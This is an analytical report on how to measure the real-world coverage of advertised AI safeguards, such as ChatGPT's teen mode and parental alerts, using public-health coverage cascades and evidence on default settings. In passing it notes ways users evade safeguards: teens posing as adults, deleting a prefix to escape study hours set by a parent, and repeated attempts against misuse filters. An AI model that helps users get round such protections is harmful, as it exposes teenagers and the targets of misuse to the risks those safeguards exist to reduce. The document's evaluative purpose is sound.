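# Measuring the Real-World Coverage of Advertised AI Safeguards

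## What coverage means and how to calculate it

Companies that sell chatbots and other AI products advertise safeguards, which are features, settings, filters or procedures meant to reduce harm from a product. Examples include an alert to a parent when a teenager writes about suicide, a restricted mode for users under 18, a privacy setting, a filter that blocks requests for help with a crime, and a watermark in an AI-generated image. Coverage is the share of at-risk use in which the safeguard is present and switched on. A safeguard that works well wherever it runs can still have low coverage, in which case most of the people who need it don't benefit from it.

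OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, advertises several kinds of safeguards. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a mode that starts automatically when a user gives an age from 13 to 17, or when OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18. The mode limits content on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and it reminds teenagers to take breaks. Parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's can get notifications "in limited high-risk situations". OpenAI (2025) also described safeguards unrelated to age, including systems that detect misuse and a router that sends conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model.

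Developers report on safeguards mainly in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's cards now include evaluations of how its models handle difficult prompts against standards written for under-18 users. These evaluations are useful evidence of how a model behaves once the teen rules are in force, but they don't measure how often the rules are in force when a real fifteen-year-old is using it. The August announcement has no figure for that. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported "encouraging engagement from families" with the company's parental controls, also without a number.

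Evidence that a company offers parental alerts does little to show that those alerts protect teenagers. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky asked about some of the steps in between in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*: how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how many families have linked accounts, how long a notification takes to reach a parent, and how often the system fails to send one that it should. Shortfalls at each of these steps can reduce protection, and the losses multiply.

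### The five shares

Take all the moments in some period when a safeguard ought to act, for instance every time a teenager tells a chatbot about a plan for self-harm. Call these the warranted moments. They make up the at-risk use. Five shares then lead from the moments to the good that the safeguard does:

- *s* is the share of warranted moments on a deployment surface that has the safeguard. A deployment surface is one route by which people use a model, such as the company's app, its programming interface, a cloud platform or another firm's product.
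- *d* is the share of the moments on those surfaces in which the system recognises an eligible user. Eligible users are the people a safeguard is meant to protect, whether or not the system recognises them.
- *a* is the share of the moments left after *s* and *d* in which the safeguard is on.
- *t* is the share of the moments left after *a* in which the safeguard acts.
- *e* is the share of those actions that help.

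Three products follow:

coverage = *s* × *d* × *a*

effective reach = *s* × *d* × *a* × *t*

benefit = *s* × *d* × *a* × *t* × *e*

Effective reach is the share of moments needing protection in which the safeguard acts. The factor *t* is the detector's sensitivity in live use, meaning the share of cases needing action that it catches. For some safeguards, one or two of the shares equal 1. For example, a misuse filter that runs on every request doesn't need to recognise the user or be turned on.

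Companies have several numbers that resemble the factor *a*. The activation rate is the share of eligible users for whom a safeguard is on, so it is measured over people, whereas *a* is measured over moments. It depends heavily on whether the safeguard is opt-in (off until someone turns it on) or opt-out (on until someone turns it off). The retention rate is the share of people who switched a safeguard on and kept it on, and it can be high even when almost nobody switched it on. Only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's break reminder, while Meta publicised that over 90% of those who enabled it kept it on, according to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*.

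Each share has to be conditional on the earlier ones, meaning that it is measured only among the moments that passed the earlier steps. Suppose a company knows that its system recognises the teenager in half of all warranted moments, and that alerts are also on in half of them. Multiplying these shares gives a quarter, but the true overlap could be anything from zero to a half. It will be near a half if parents mostly link accounts on which the teenager has already given a true age. In general, when two shares *p* and *q* have the same base, their overlap lies between *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two. To calculate the overlap exactly, the company needs to know the share of moments with alerts on among those in which the system recognised the teenager.

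Real figures from HIV treatment illustrate the opposite mistake. *Global HIV statistics* (2026), a fact sheet from the United Nations programme on HIV (UNAIDS), estimates that in 2025, 88% of people living with HIV knew their status, 89% of those who knew were on treatment, and 95% of those on treatment had the virus suppressed. Multiplying these gives 74%, which matches the UNAIDS figure for suppression among everyone with HIV. The fact sheet also reports that 78% of all people with HIV were on treatment. That figure already accounts for undiagnosed people, so using it in place of the 89% would count them twice and give 65%.

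The same rule applies to any substitute for *t*. A detection rate measured on scripted prompts can be used in the chain only if the scripts resemble the moments that pass the first three steps. Teenagers who gave their true age and accepted a parent's link may well write about their troubles differently from other teenagers.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a parental alert exists on surfaces that carry 90% of at-risk use (*s* = 0.9). The system recognises the teenager in 80% of the moments on those surfaces (*d* = 0.8). Where the alert is on, it fires in half of the moments that warrant it (*t* = 0.5), and 40% of the alerts do some good (*e* = 0.4). The only thing that varies is whether the alert is on.

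| | Alert on in 5% of recognised moments (*a* = 0.05) | Alert on in 95% (*a* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3.6% | 68.4% |
| Effective reach | 1.8% | 34.2% |
| Benefit | 0.7% | 13.7% |

Out of 1,000 moments when a teenager needs help, the first version helps in about 7 and the second in about 137. Both versions use the same detector, so the company could report the same test result in its system card for either one.

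Because the shares multiply, a 10% proportional increase in any of them raises the benefit by 10%, but some have more room to improve than others. In the first version, a perfect detector would double the benefit to 1.4%, putting the alert on every surface would add about a ninth, and turning the alert on for every recognised teenager would multiply the benefit by twenty. In the second version, turning the alert on for more recognised teenagers would add almost nothing, and most of the possible gain lies in better detection and in alerts that parents can act on.

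The example probably overstates the benefit of switching to a default, since it holds *t* and *e* fixed while *a* changes. Parents who look for an alert setting are likely to be the ones who read the alert and know what to do with it, whereas a default also includes everyone else. If *e* fell from 0.4 to 0.2 as a result, the benefit in the second version would be 6.8%, which is half the figure in the table but still more than nine times the opt-in figure. Anyone comparing the two designs should measure *t* and *e* again under each.

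The formula also counts only moments that warranted action, so it leaves out false positives, where a detector acts without cause. A system that alerted parents to every message would score *t* = 1, but it would be useless to the parents and a serious intrusion on the teenager. False positives need a separate count alongside the benefit.

### Choosing the denominator

The chain starts from at-risk moments, but companies more often have figures for accounts, and the two bases can give very different answers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a sevenfold difference, according to the article *ChatGPT* in the German outlet Heise. With the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026, 0.07% would still be about 630,000 people a week.

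With shares that small, the percentage of all accounts covered is a nearly useless measure of protection. A safeguard that is on for 99.9% of accounts could, in principle, be off for all of those 630,000. A better response rate doesn't measure coverage of these accounts either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. That is roughly a gain in *t* for people using the updated default model.

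A second invented example shows how much the choice of base can change the result. A service has 1,000 teenage accounts, 900 belonging to light users and 100 to heavy users. Every account is on a surface that offers the alert, and the system recognises every teenager, so coverage depends only on whether the alert is switched on. It is on for 60% of the light users and 20% of the heavy users. Within each group, teenagers with the alert on use the product in much the same way as those with it off. The heavy users talk to the chatbot more and have most of the at-risk conversations, and their at-risk conversations are on average four times as serious as those of the light users.

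| Base | Light users | Heavy users | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 900 | 100 | 56% |
| Conversations | 9,000 | 6,000 | 44% |
| At-risk conversations | 20 | 80 | 28% |
| At-risk conversations, weighted by severity | 20 | 320 | 22% |

All four percentages are correct. A company that wanted to look good would choose the first. The gap between the first and the third has an exact form:

coverage of at-risk use = average coverage per account + (covariance of coverage and risk ÷ average risk)

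Risk here means the number of at-risk conversations per account, and the covariance is negative when accounts with more risk have less coverage. In the example, dividing the covariance of −0.028 by the average risk of 0.1 gives a correction of −28 percentage points. If coverage and risk were uncorrelated, the correction would be zero and the simple average would be accurate. The simple average overstates coverage in the case that matters most, when the people in the greatest danger are the least covered.

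Chatbots may show that pattern too, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". If people in distress tend to have the long conversations, an average over all conversations will overstate how well the safeguards work for them. The HIV figures have the same problem. The worldwide chain ends at 74%, but for children under 15 the three shares are 65%, 84% and 85%, which multiply to 46%. Children are only 1.3 million of the 41 million people living with HIV, so they barely affect the worldwide figure.

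Even "at-risk conversation" needs a more precise definition, because danger does not always show in a single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) concerns risk that emerges over time through subtle or evolving cues, which a count of single messages would miss. Counting people instead can make a weak detector look strong. Suppose a teenager has four moments in a month that warrant an alert, and the detector has a 50% chance of catching each one. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one alert would be 94%. They are probably far from independent, since a detector that misreads how one teenager writes will tend to do so again.

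For most purposes, at-risk conversations seem to be the best main base for calculating coverage. Accounts are easier to count and harder to dispute, which is a reason to publish account-based figures as well. Weighting by severity comes closest to measuring what people care about, but someone has to decide how much worse one case is than another, and the result means little unless the weights are public.

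### The origin of the idea in public health

Health planners faced this problem too, because a district can have a clinic without its sick people getting well. In 1978 Tanahashi proposed measuring a health service's coverage in five successive stages, which *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar* summarises. Availability coverage counts the people for whom the service is available, and accessibility coverage those who can use it. Acceptability coverage counts those willing to use it, contact coverage those who do use it, and effectiveness coverage those who receive effective care.

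These categories fit AI safeguards loosely. Availability is close to *s*. Access corresponds to *d*, and a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult has an access problem. Willingness and contact together resemble *a*, at least for a safeguard that someone must turn on. Effective care includes both *t* and *e*.

Later researchers turned these stages into a measure called effective coverage. Marsh, Muzigaba and colleagues (2020), in *Effective coverage measurement in maternal, newborn, child, and adolescent health and nutrition*, report the advice of an expert group that the World Health Organization and UNICEF convened in 2019. The group objected that ordinary coverage, the proportion of people in need who receive care, ignores the quality of the care and so can overstate the benefit. It defined effective coverage as the proportion of people in need of a service whose health benefits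 from it. In the terms used above, this measures benefit, the step after effective reach.

The group laid out a cascade of seven steps, each conditional on the one before. For childbirth, it starts with all pregnant women and girls, then narrows to those who go to a facility, those whose facility has the staff and supplies, and those who receive the care. It then narrows to those who receive care to a proper standard, those who follow the advice (for instance, by staying for the postnatal checks), and those who end up healthy with a healthy baby. *Socioeconomic inequalities in effective service coverage*, a comparison of 39 low- and middle-income countries, applies a shorter cascade with the same rule.

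The last step is hard to measure in health care too. Marsh and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes directly when a service has a proven effect that can be attributed to it. Their main example is HIV treatment, where the drugs lead to viral suppression. For counselling or routine antenatal visits, where many things affect the result, they prefer to stop at measuring whether people received care of the right quality. *Effective coverage for maternal health*, which builds cascades for antenatal care in seven countries, treats the final two steps as not relevant or not feasible to measure. An alert to a parent is more like counselling than HIV treatment, because what happens next depends on the parent, the teenager and whatever else is going on at home. Effective reach may therefore be the last figure in the chain that a company can measure routinely, with *e* left to occasional studies.

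A second line of work separates the people a programme serves from the organisations that deliver it. *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999) introduced the RE-AIM framework, named after its five dimensions: reach, efficacy (later effectiveness), adoption, implementation and maintenance. Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019) give the current definitions in *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*. Reach is the number and proportion of people who take part, and how well they represent the intended population. Effectiveness is the programme's effect on important outcomes, including harmful ones. Adoption is the equivalent of reach for settings and staff, such as how many clinics or schools agree to run the programme, and which ones. Implementation covers whether staff deliver the programme as intended, and at what cost. Maintenance is whether the effect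 lasts six months or more and whether the programme becomes routine.

Adoption is the easiest dimension to forget with AI. When other firms build products on a developer's model, a safeguard the developer offers them protects their customers only if the firms adopt it, so *s* can be much lower than the developer's own app would suggest. Maintenance matters because the formula doesn't account for time, so a coverage figure from launch week is weak evidence of coverage the following spring. Reviews of studies that used RE-AIM found that researchers reported adoption, maintenance and representativeness least often.

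Even some of the people who devised the multiplication method have criticised it. In *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs*, Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues (2006) proposed scoring a programme by reach times effectiveness, with deductions for unequal uptake, unequal results and negative effects. Their example is a health department choosing between two ways to help smokers quit. A telephone programme gets 80% of smokers to take part but has a small effect (0.20), while a group course gets 25% and has a large effect (0.65). The products are almost equal, at 0.160 and 0.163. After the deductions, the course scores higher (0.078 against 0.03), mainly because the telephone programme loses points for working better for women and better-off people. The ranking reverses when adoption and delivery are considered, because far more settings could adopt and deliver the telephone programme,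 so the department would probably choose it.

Glasgow and Klesges's group conceded that nobody can prove that multiplying reach by effectiveness is better than adding them, and that a summary score can hide important differences. They had to choose a method because an effect size is not a share of anything. The terms in *s* × *d* × *a* × *t* × *e* are conditional shares, so the rules of probability require multiplying them. The result can still hide such differences. Quite different products can have a benefit of 2%, and only the separate shares show whether the problem is that people don't turn the safeguard on or that it detects poorly.

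### Where the comparison with health care fails

UNAIDS can say that about 5 million people have HIV without knowing it because it estimates the number of infections separately from the number of diagnoses. An AI company may have no such independent estimate. If it finds at-risk conversations with much the same software that triggers the safeguard, the moments that software misses will be missing from the denominator too. Suppose there were 1,000 warranted moments, the software flagged 600 of them, and the safeguard acted in 500 of those. The company would calculate *t* as 83%, but the true value would be 50%.

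A more basic difference is that most patients want to get better, while many users would rather not have the safeguard. A teenager can register as an adult. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers could also leave study hours set by a parent by deleting a prefix. Health planners meet reluctance too, and Tanahashi's acceptability stage allows for it, but someone who declines a vaccine is usually easy to count as unvaccinated. A teenager who passes for an adult is recorded as one in the company's data, so any count of eligible users based on those data leaves them out.

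The problem is worse with misuse filters, because the user and the person who needs protection are often different people. A fraud filter protects the people the fraudster would have written to, and the fraudster has good reason to get around it, which makes *s* unstable. Suppose a filter is present on surfaces that carry 90% of the misuse, and half of the misusers there leave. Coverage of the remaining misuse falls to about 82% if they give up, but to 45% if they move to a product without a filter. In both cases, the company sees misuse halve on its own surfaces.

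Coverage also depends on how many times a person can try. If a filter stops 90% of attempts, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody closes the account. For safeguards of this kind, the useful figure is the share of determined people who fail to get through, measured across all the products and attempts open to them.

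## How default settings change the use of savings plans, privacy tools and account security

A company that offers a safeguard also chooses its default, which is what happens when the user does nothing. The default most directly affects *a*, the share of moments in which the safeguard is on. AI companies have published very little about how their defaults affect *a*, so most of the evidence comes from pensions, organ donation, cookie notices and login security.

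The classic study concerns the 401(k), an American workplace savings plan into which employees pay part of their wages. Employees traditionally had to sign up for it. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported on a large US company that had started to enrol new employees automatically, while letting them opt out. Choi, Laibson and colleagues noted in a later chapter that, after fifteen months, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new hires but only 11 points higher across the whole company, because the new default did not apply to existing employees. Similarly, if a company turned on a safeguard only for new accounts, coverage across all accounts would at first rise much less than coverage among new ones.

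Two years later, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published a study in which they asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did, and when there was no default and people had to choose, 79% did. Participants could change the default answer with one mouse click. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four where people had to register as donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. In seven where the law presumed consent, between 86% and nearly 100% counted as donors because they hadn't objected. These countries differ in other ways too, so the experiment is better evidence of the default's effect, even though its participants were making hypothetical choices.

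*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, an opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations compared with opt-in. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, that came to about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, with 46 datasets showing a statistically significant increase, ten showing no significant effect, and two showing a significant decrease. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these mixed results with some researchers' earlier description of default effects as "both powerful and law-like". A company that switches a safeguard to opt-out should expect uptake to rise, but it can't assume the increase will be close to 27 points.

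### Why people keep the default

Changing a setting takes effort, both to find it and to decide what one wants. People may also read the default as advice from whoever set it. And they may treat the current setting as a reference point, and so give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people keep the default because switching takes clicks and forms, making the switch easier should shrink the default effect. If they treat the default as advice, the effect should shrink when they distrust the source or know that the default was chosen by lottery. If they use the default as a reference point, the effect should shrink when they think about the alternative first.

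In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Dinner, Johnson and colleagues tried to separate the causes of default effects using a choice between light bulbs. Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted their home with either cheap, inefficient bulbs or expensive, efficient ones, and would swap them for free. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44% chose the inefficient bulbs when those were already in place, compared with 20% when the efficient ones were. Participants wrote down their thoughts before choosing, and tended to think earlier and more often of points in favour of the bulb they already had. Statistically, these thoughts could account for the whole default effect. In a later experiment, the researchers weakened the effect by changing the order in which people considered the options.

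People who said they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes, or had picked the easier option, were no more likely than others to keep the default. This is some evidence against the idea that people keep defaults because they take them as advice or want to avoid effort. But people don't always know why they chose something, and the swap was imaginary and free, so keeping the default saved little effort.

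Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, worked with Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which offered a savings account to 949 of its employees. An open lottery set each employee's default contribution at 0% or 5% of salary, so employees had no reason to read the default as their employer's advice. They could change it by sending a text message or telling the personnel department. Even so, those who started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute. The 5% default raised participation about as much as offering to add 50% to every contribution.

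Text-message reminders made no significant difference. Only a financial consultation got people to switch, and its most useful part seems to have been a calculation of how much they would save at different rates. Employees who tended to procrastinate were also more likely to keep their randomly assigned default. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people stay with the default mainly because working out what to do takes mental effort and they habitually postpone it.

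Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for the same causes across their 58 datasets. Two coders rated how strongly each study's design presented the default as a recommendation or as the status quo, and how easy it made keeping the default. Defaults had larger effects when they were presented as a recommendation or the status quo, but how easy they were to keep made no significant difference. However, the ratings were rough, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch.

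People probably keep different default settings for different reasons, so the best remedy may differ too. A chatbot's privacy switch may be only a few taps away, but users can't easily tell how they would be affected if a company trained a model on their conversations. If that is the obstacle, explaining the consequences will do more than making the switch more prominent. For parental alerts, the advice implied by the default could matter more, since a parent who finds an alert switched off may reasonably conclude that the company thinks most families don't need it.

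### How much of the effect lasts

Published studies often overstate how well an intervention works at scale. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) examined nudges, which are light-touch changes such as reminders and simpler letters. It compared trials published in academic journals with trials that two "nudge units" had run for US government agencies. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials but by 1.4 points in the 126 government trials, which covered over 23 million people. The 2022 published version attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

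It would be a mistake to shrink the 27 points for defaults by the same proportion, because DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their comparison and noted that defaults tend to have larger effects than other nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for selective publication and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, although such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

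The 1.4-point gain is more useful as a guide to what happens when the default stays the same. A company that leaves parental alerts off by default and emails parents to recommend them is running a campaign much like those of the government agencies, so it should probably expect a similar gain.

Defaults in savings plans can raise saving much less over several years than first-year results suggest. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in the contribution rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as one could from early studies, suggests that these policies raise saving by 2.6 percentage points of income. After accounting for later events, Choi and colleagues estimated a gain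 of 0.6 points, 77% less.

Several things reduced the gain. Employees outside the automatic schemes later raised their contributions on their own. People changed jobs often, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep their employer's matching payments, and departing employees cashed out 42% of their balances. Acceptance of the automatic increases was also low. Across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third, compared with about 85% in earlier research. Using the 60 to 63% acceptance rates from plans run by Vanguard, a large administrator, would raise the gain from both policies together only from 0.8 to 1.1 points.

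Not all of this applies to software, which has no equivalent of cashing out savings. But employees' refusals of contribution increases do seem relevant. Each increase takes more of the employee's pay, and a break reminder similarly interrupts the user every time it appears. A setting that keeps conversations out of training barely affects the user once it is on, so a smaller share of users will probably keep the reminder.

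In Vanguard's plans with automatic features, 52% of new employees had left their firm within three years. Teenagers also replace their accounts, which is roughly like changing jobs, and each new account starts with the default settings. This turns an opt-out safeguard back on, but if a parent had to link the old account, they must link the new one too.

### Registered donors and actual transplants

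A high activation rate may have little effect on the final outcome, as organ donation shows. Johnson and Goldstein found that registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher in opt-out countries than in opt-in countries. After adjusting for differences in transplant services, education and religion, they found that opt-out countries had only 16% more actual donors (16.4 per million people against 14.1).

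Registered donors become actual donors only if they die in a way that leaves their organs usable, in a hospital with staff who can arrange a transplant, and usually only if their family agrees. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the field, therefore treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in transplant services.

Studies that follow countries through a change to opt-out organ donation tend to find smaller effects than studies that compare different countries. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. On average, the switch added 1.2 deceased donors per million people, or 7%, an increase that could be due to chance. The rate rose by about 5 per million in both Wales and Argentina and fell by 3 per million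 in England.

Eight of the ten countries with the most deceased organ donations in 2022 had opt-out systems, according to *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*. The same article points out that countries usually reform other parts of their donation systems when they change the law, and that the law alone makes little or no visible long-term difference.

England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out consent for organ donation in 2020, and Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) studied the results in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*. England's law was meant to increase donation, but the number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. The share of families who agreed to donation when staff asked them also fell, from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. The pandemic disrupted the early years, public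 opinion of the health service worsened, and evaluators commissioned by the government thought it unlikely that the law had caused the decline in consent.

Much of the problem lies with people who never registered a decision. In recent years, English families have refused donation in more than half of the cases that relied on presumed consent. Dutch families generally agreed when the dead person had registered a yes, but refused more than half the time when the register recorded only "no objection". Families seem to treat silence as weaker evidence of a person's wishes than an explicit choice. Parents might respond the same way to an alert they never asked for, which is another reason to expect a lower *e* under a default.

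The Dutch figures also show how a change in the denominator can look like progress. Family consent rose from 48% in 2020 to 60% in 2021, but staff had stopped approaching many families of people who had registered as non-donors, so the rate no longer included those families' refusals. Among all potential donors, consent stayed at about 35% from 2017 to 2025.

### Privacy settings and login security

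Digital products give a more direct comparison, though the companies that hold the data publish little of it. In an independent set of field experiments, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues varied the cookie notice on a German online shop and recorded what more than 80,000 visitors did. Visitors were more willing to accept tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Pre-ticked boxes also had a large effect. Utz's group estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party tracking if every box started empty and they had to consent to each purpose.

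That result can't be attributed to inertia alone, because most visitors to a shop have no reason to want third-party tracking and would probably leave the boxes empty even if they thought carefully. Low uptake of a safeguard is harder to interpret, because some people who leave it off would want it if they understood it.

Apple changed a similar choice on a much larger scale in April 2021. Until then, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps and websites unless the user turned this off in the settings. Apps must now ask first, and the user must tap one of two answers. Flurry, an analytics company, estimated in the first weeks after the change that about 4% of US users allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, a rival, reported shares several times higher, largely because it counted only people who had seen a prompt.

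Two-factor login, the usual safeguard for account security, requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. Twitter introduced it in 2013 as an opt-in feature. The company reported that 2.3% of active accounts had it on in the second half of 2020, and that most of those relied on text messages, the least secure method available. A year later the share was 2.6%. Employees who weren't automatically enrolled in savings plans caught up considerably within a few years, but very few Twitter users had turned on two-factor login after seven. A likely reason is that nothing makes people think about login security until someone steals their account.

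In 2018 Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used two-step verification, the company's name for two-factor login. Google began enrolling people automatically in 2021. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million, and it reported that account compromises among them had fallen by half.

This is some of the best evidence that a protective default can reduce harm as well as raise an activation rate. But Google gave no comparison group for the fall it reported among enrolled users, so part of the change could have other causes. Google also started with accounts that already had backup details, such as a recovery phone number, to avoid locking people out. The owners of those accounts may have been more careful than average, and people without backup details, who may be easier targets, had to wait.

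### Training on chatbot conversations

For chatbots, the best-documented default works against the user's privacy. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford (2025) read the privacy policies of six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and concluded that all six appear to train their models on people's chats by default. This report treats the setting that keeps chats out of training as the safeguard. Companies describe that setting as an opt-out, but the safeguard is opt-in because users have to turn it on.

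Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had been an exception until August 2025, when it changed its consumer terms. The new terms let it train on new and resumed chats from users who allowed it, and keep that data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had to respond by October 8 to keep using the product. The notice showed a large button to accept the new terms and a smaller switch to allow training, which was already on. Someone who pressed the button without noticing the switch therefore agreed to training.

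The default also depends on how people access the product. Anthropic's change did not apply to its business products or API, and OpenAI likewise doesn't train on business customers' data by default. An employee who uses a chatbot through a company account may be protected without changing any settings, but lose that protection when using the same chatbot through a personal account at home.

None of the six developers appears to publish the share of users who turn training off, so *a* is unknown for this safeguard. Research on defaults suggests that the share is low, since the decision is hard to think through and easy to postpone. But distrust weakens the effect of defaults, and some users feel strongly about privacy. Responses to Apple's prompt show that many people refuse a particular use of their data when asked plainly.

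Even a published opt-out rate could overstate how many conversations are protected. Turning training off protects later conversations, but it can't remove earlier ones from a model that has already learned from them. Suppose 20% of users have training off in December, and all of them switched it off that month. If everyone chats at the same steady rate, the opt-out has covered less than 2% of the year's conversations.

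### Three designs that people call a default

"On by default" can describe products that work quite differently. It usually means the safeguard is on and the user can remove it, as with Google's automatic enrolment, TikTok's daily time limit for teenagers, and Instagram's break reminders for teenagers since Meta turned them on. How hard it is to remove matters a great deal. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe how Chile, while keeping organ donation opt-out, went from letting people opt out by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards to requiring a notarised statement.

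A forced choice has no default, because the user can't continue without answering. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, it produced almost as many organ donors as the opt-out version. It can also reveal refusals that would otherwise stay hidden. The Netherlands wrote to every adult asking for a decision, and recorded "no objection" for those who didn't reply. By January 2026, 31% had registered a no, compared with 4% in England, which presumed consent without asking everyone. A forced choice would give a company a better record of what parents want, and some parents would refuse alerts that they would have kept if nobody had asked.

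Some people can't or won't decide. When Virginia required residents to answer a question about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. A company that forces a choice still needs a rule for users who are undecided.

In the remaining design, the safeguard is on and users can't turn it off. Most misuse filters work like this. In 2023, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, began to require two-factor login for people who contribute code, and about 95% of those who received the requirement complied. Requiring a safeguard makes *a* close to 1 among the people who remain, but it can drive others to a different product, which lowers *s*. Companies can also impose terms that favour themselves in this way. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see, and in most countries users can't opt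 out.

For children's products, it also matters who can remove the safeguard. A setting that a parent can change but a teenager can't is compulsory for the teenager, so its activation rate should be much higher than if the teenager could change it, provided that the company has correctly identified the teenager's age and parent.

### The case against protective defaults

The main objection to defaults is about autonomy. Defaults work largely because people don't get round to deciding, so keeping one is poor evidence of consent. In the Afghan experiment, only six of 472 employees actively chose to contribute 5%, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. Employees who started at 5% and stayed there may therefore not have wanted that rate in particular.

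Leaving a safeguard off is also a default, and it works through the same inertia. Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment can be used to compare how far each default departs from what people would choose. When people had to choose, 79% agreed to be donors. Under opt-in, 42% were donors, so at least 37 in every 100 people were left out but would have agreed if asked. Under opt-out, 82% were donors, a net excess of about 3 in 100. Opt-out was therefore much closer to what people wanted in this case. Opt-in would be closer for a safeguard that few people want, such as a teenage content filter applied to adults.

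Some evidence also suggests that people come to like what a default gave them. After six months, the Afghan company stopped its matching payments and asked all employees to decide whether to keep saving. About 45% chose to, and participation was a quarter higher among those who had started at 5%. Habit may explain part of this, but these employees had to make an active choice and no longer had a subsidy.

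Protective defaults can also keep people from things they need. Two-factor login can lock out someone who has lost a phone, and a filter meant to keep teenagers from harmful material can block a sensible question about health. Making the safeguard easy to turn off deals with most of these complaints when the user bears the risk and can judge it. This works less well for a teenager in distress, who may turn the safeguard off when it is needed. In that case, a safeguard that restricts less but is harder to turn off may be the better compromise.

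A default may also make people relax because they believe it has solved the problem. Güntürkün and colleagues found that switching to opt-out organ donation was associated with a 29% fall in living donors, who give an organ such as a kidney while alive. In surveys and experiments, they traced this partly to a belief that presumed consent had already secured enough organs. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* also notes that living kidney transplants are more common under opt-in. The size of the 29% estimate is uncertain because it rests on only six countries, three of which switched during the pandemic.

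Parents could react similarly to an alert that is on for every linked account, and assume that no message means no trouble. Nobody seems to have tested this for chatbots. A company could test it by introducing the default for some families before others and asking parents in both groups how often they talk to their teenager about what the teenager uses the chatbot for.

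## Parental controls and break reminders that someone must switch on

ChatGPT's alerts to parents are on by default, but only for teenagers with a linked account, and linking is opt-in. The factor *a* for these alerts therefore depends almost entirely on how many families link their accounts. A break reminder is simpler because one person can turn it on alone, yet very few teenagers turned on Instagram's while it was opt-in. Social media companies have released some figures on both kinds of tool, mostly under pressure, and these are the best available guide to what happens when someone has to set up a safeguard.

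### The steps of linking two accounts

OpenAI introduced linking between parents' and teenagers' accounts in September 2025. Its help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, describes a process in which families can drop out at several steps. A parent first has to learn that the controls exist. The parent and the teenager each need a ChatGPT account. One of them sends an invitation to the other's phone number or email address, and the other has to accept it. Invitations can expire, and the recipient has to be signed in to the personal account that matches the address on the invitation, so an invitation sent to an old email address may never reach the account the teenager uses. Each teenager can link to only one parent, which could leave out the second household in a separated family.

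OpenAI then runs identity checks, which can take several hours, though a representative told Tech Times UK that linking "is often much faster" (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). The delay matters most to parents who set up the controls because something has just frightened them. Common Sense Media received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked test accounts, though its testers said some had been linked for over three hours.

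Once the accounts are linked, alerts and a filter for sensitive content are on by default. The parent has to schedule quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and has to opt out to keep OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations. Either side can remove the link at any time, which stops the alerts, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager removes it.
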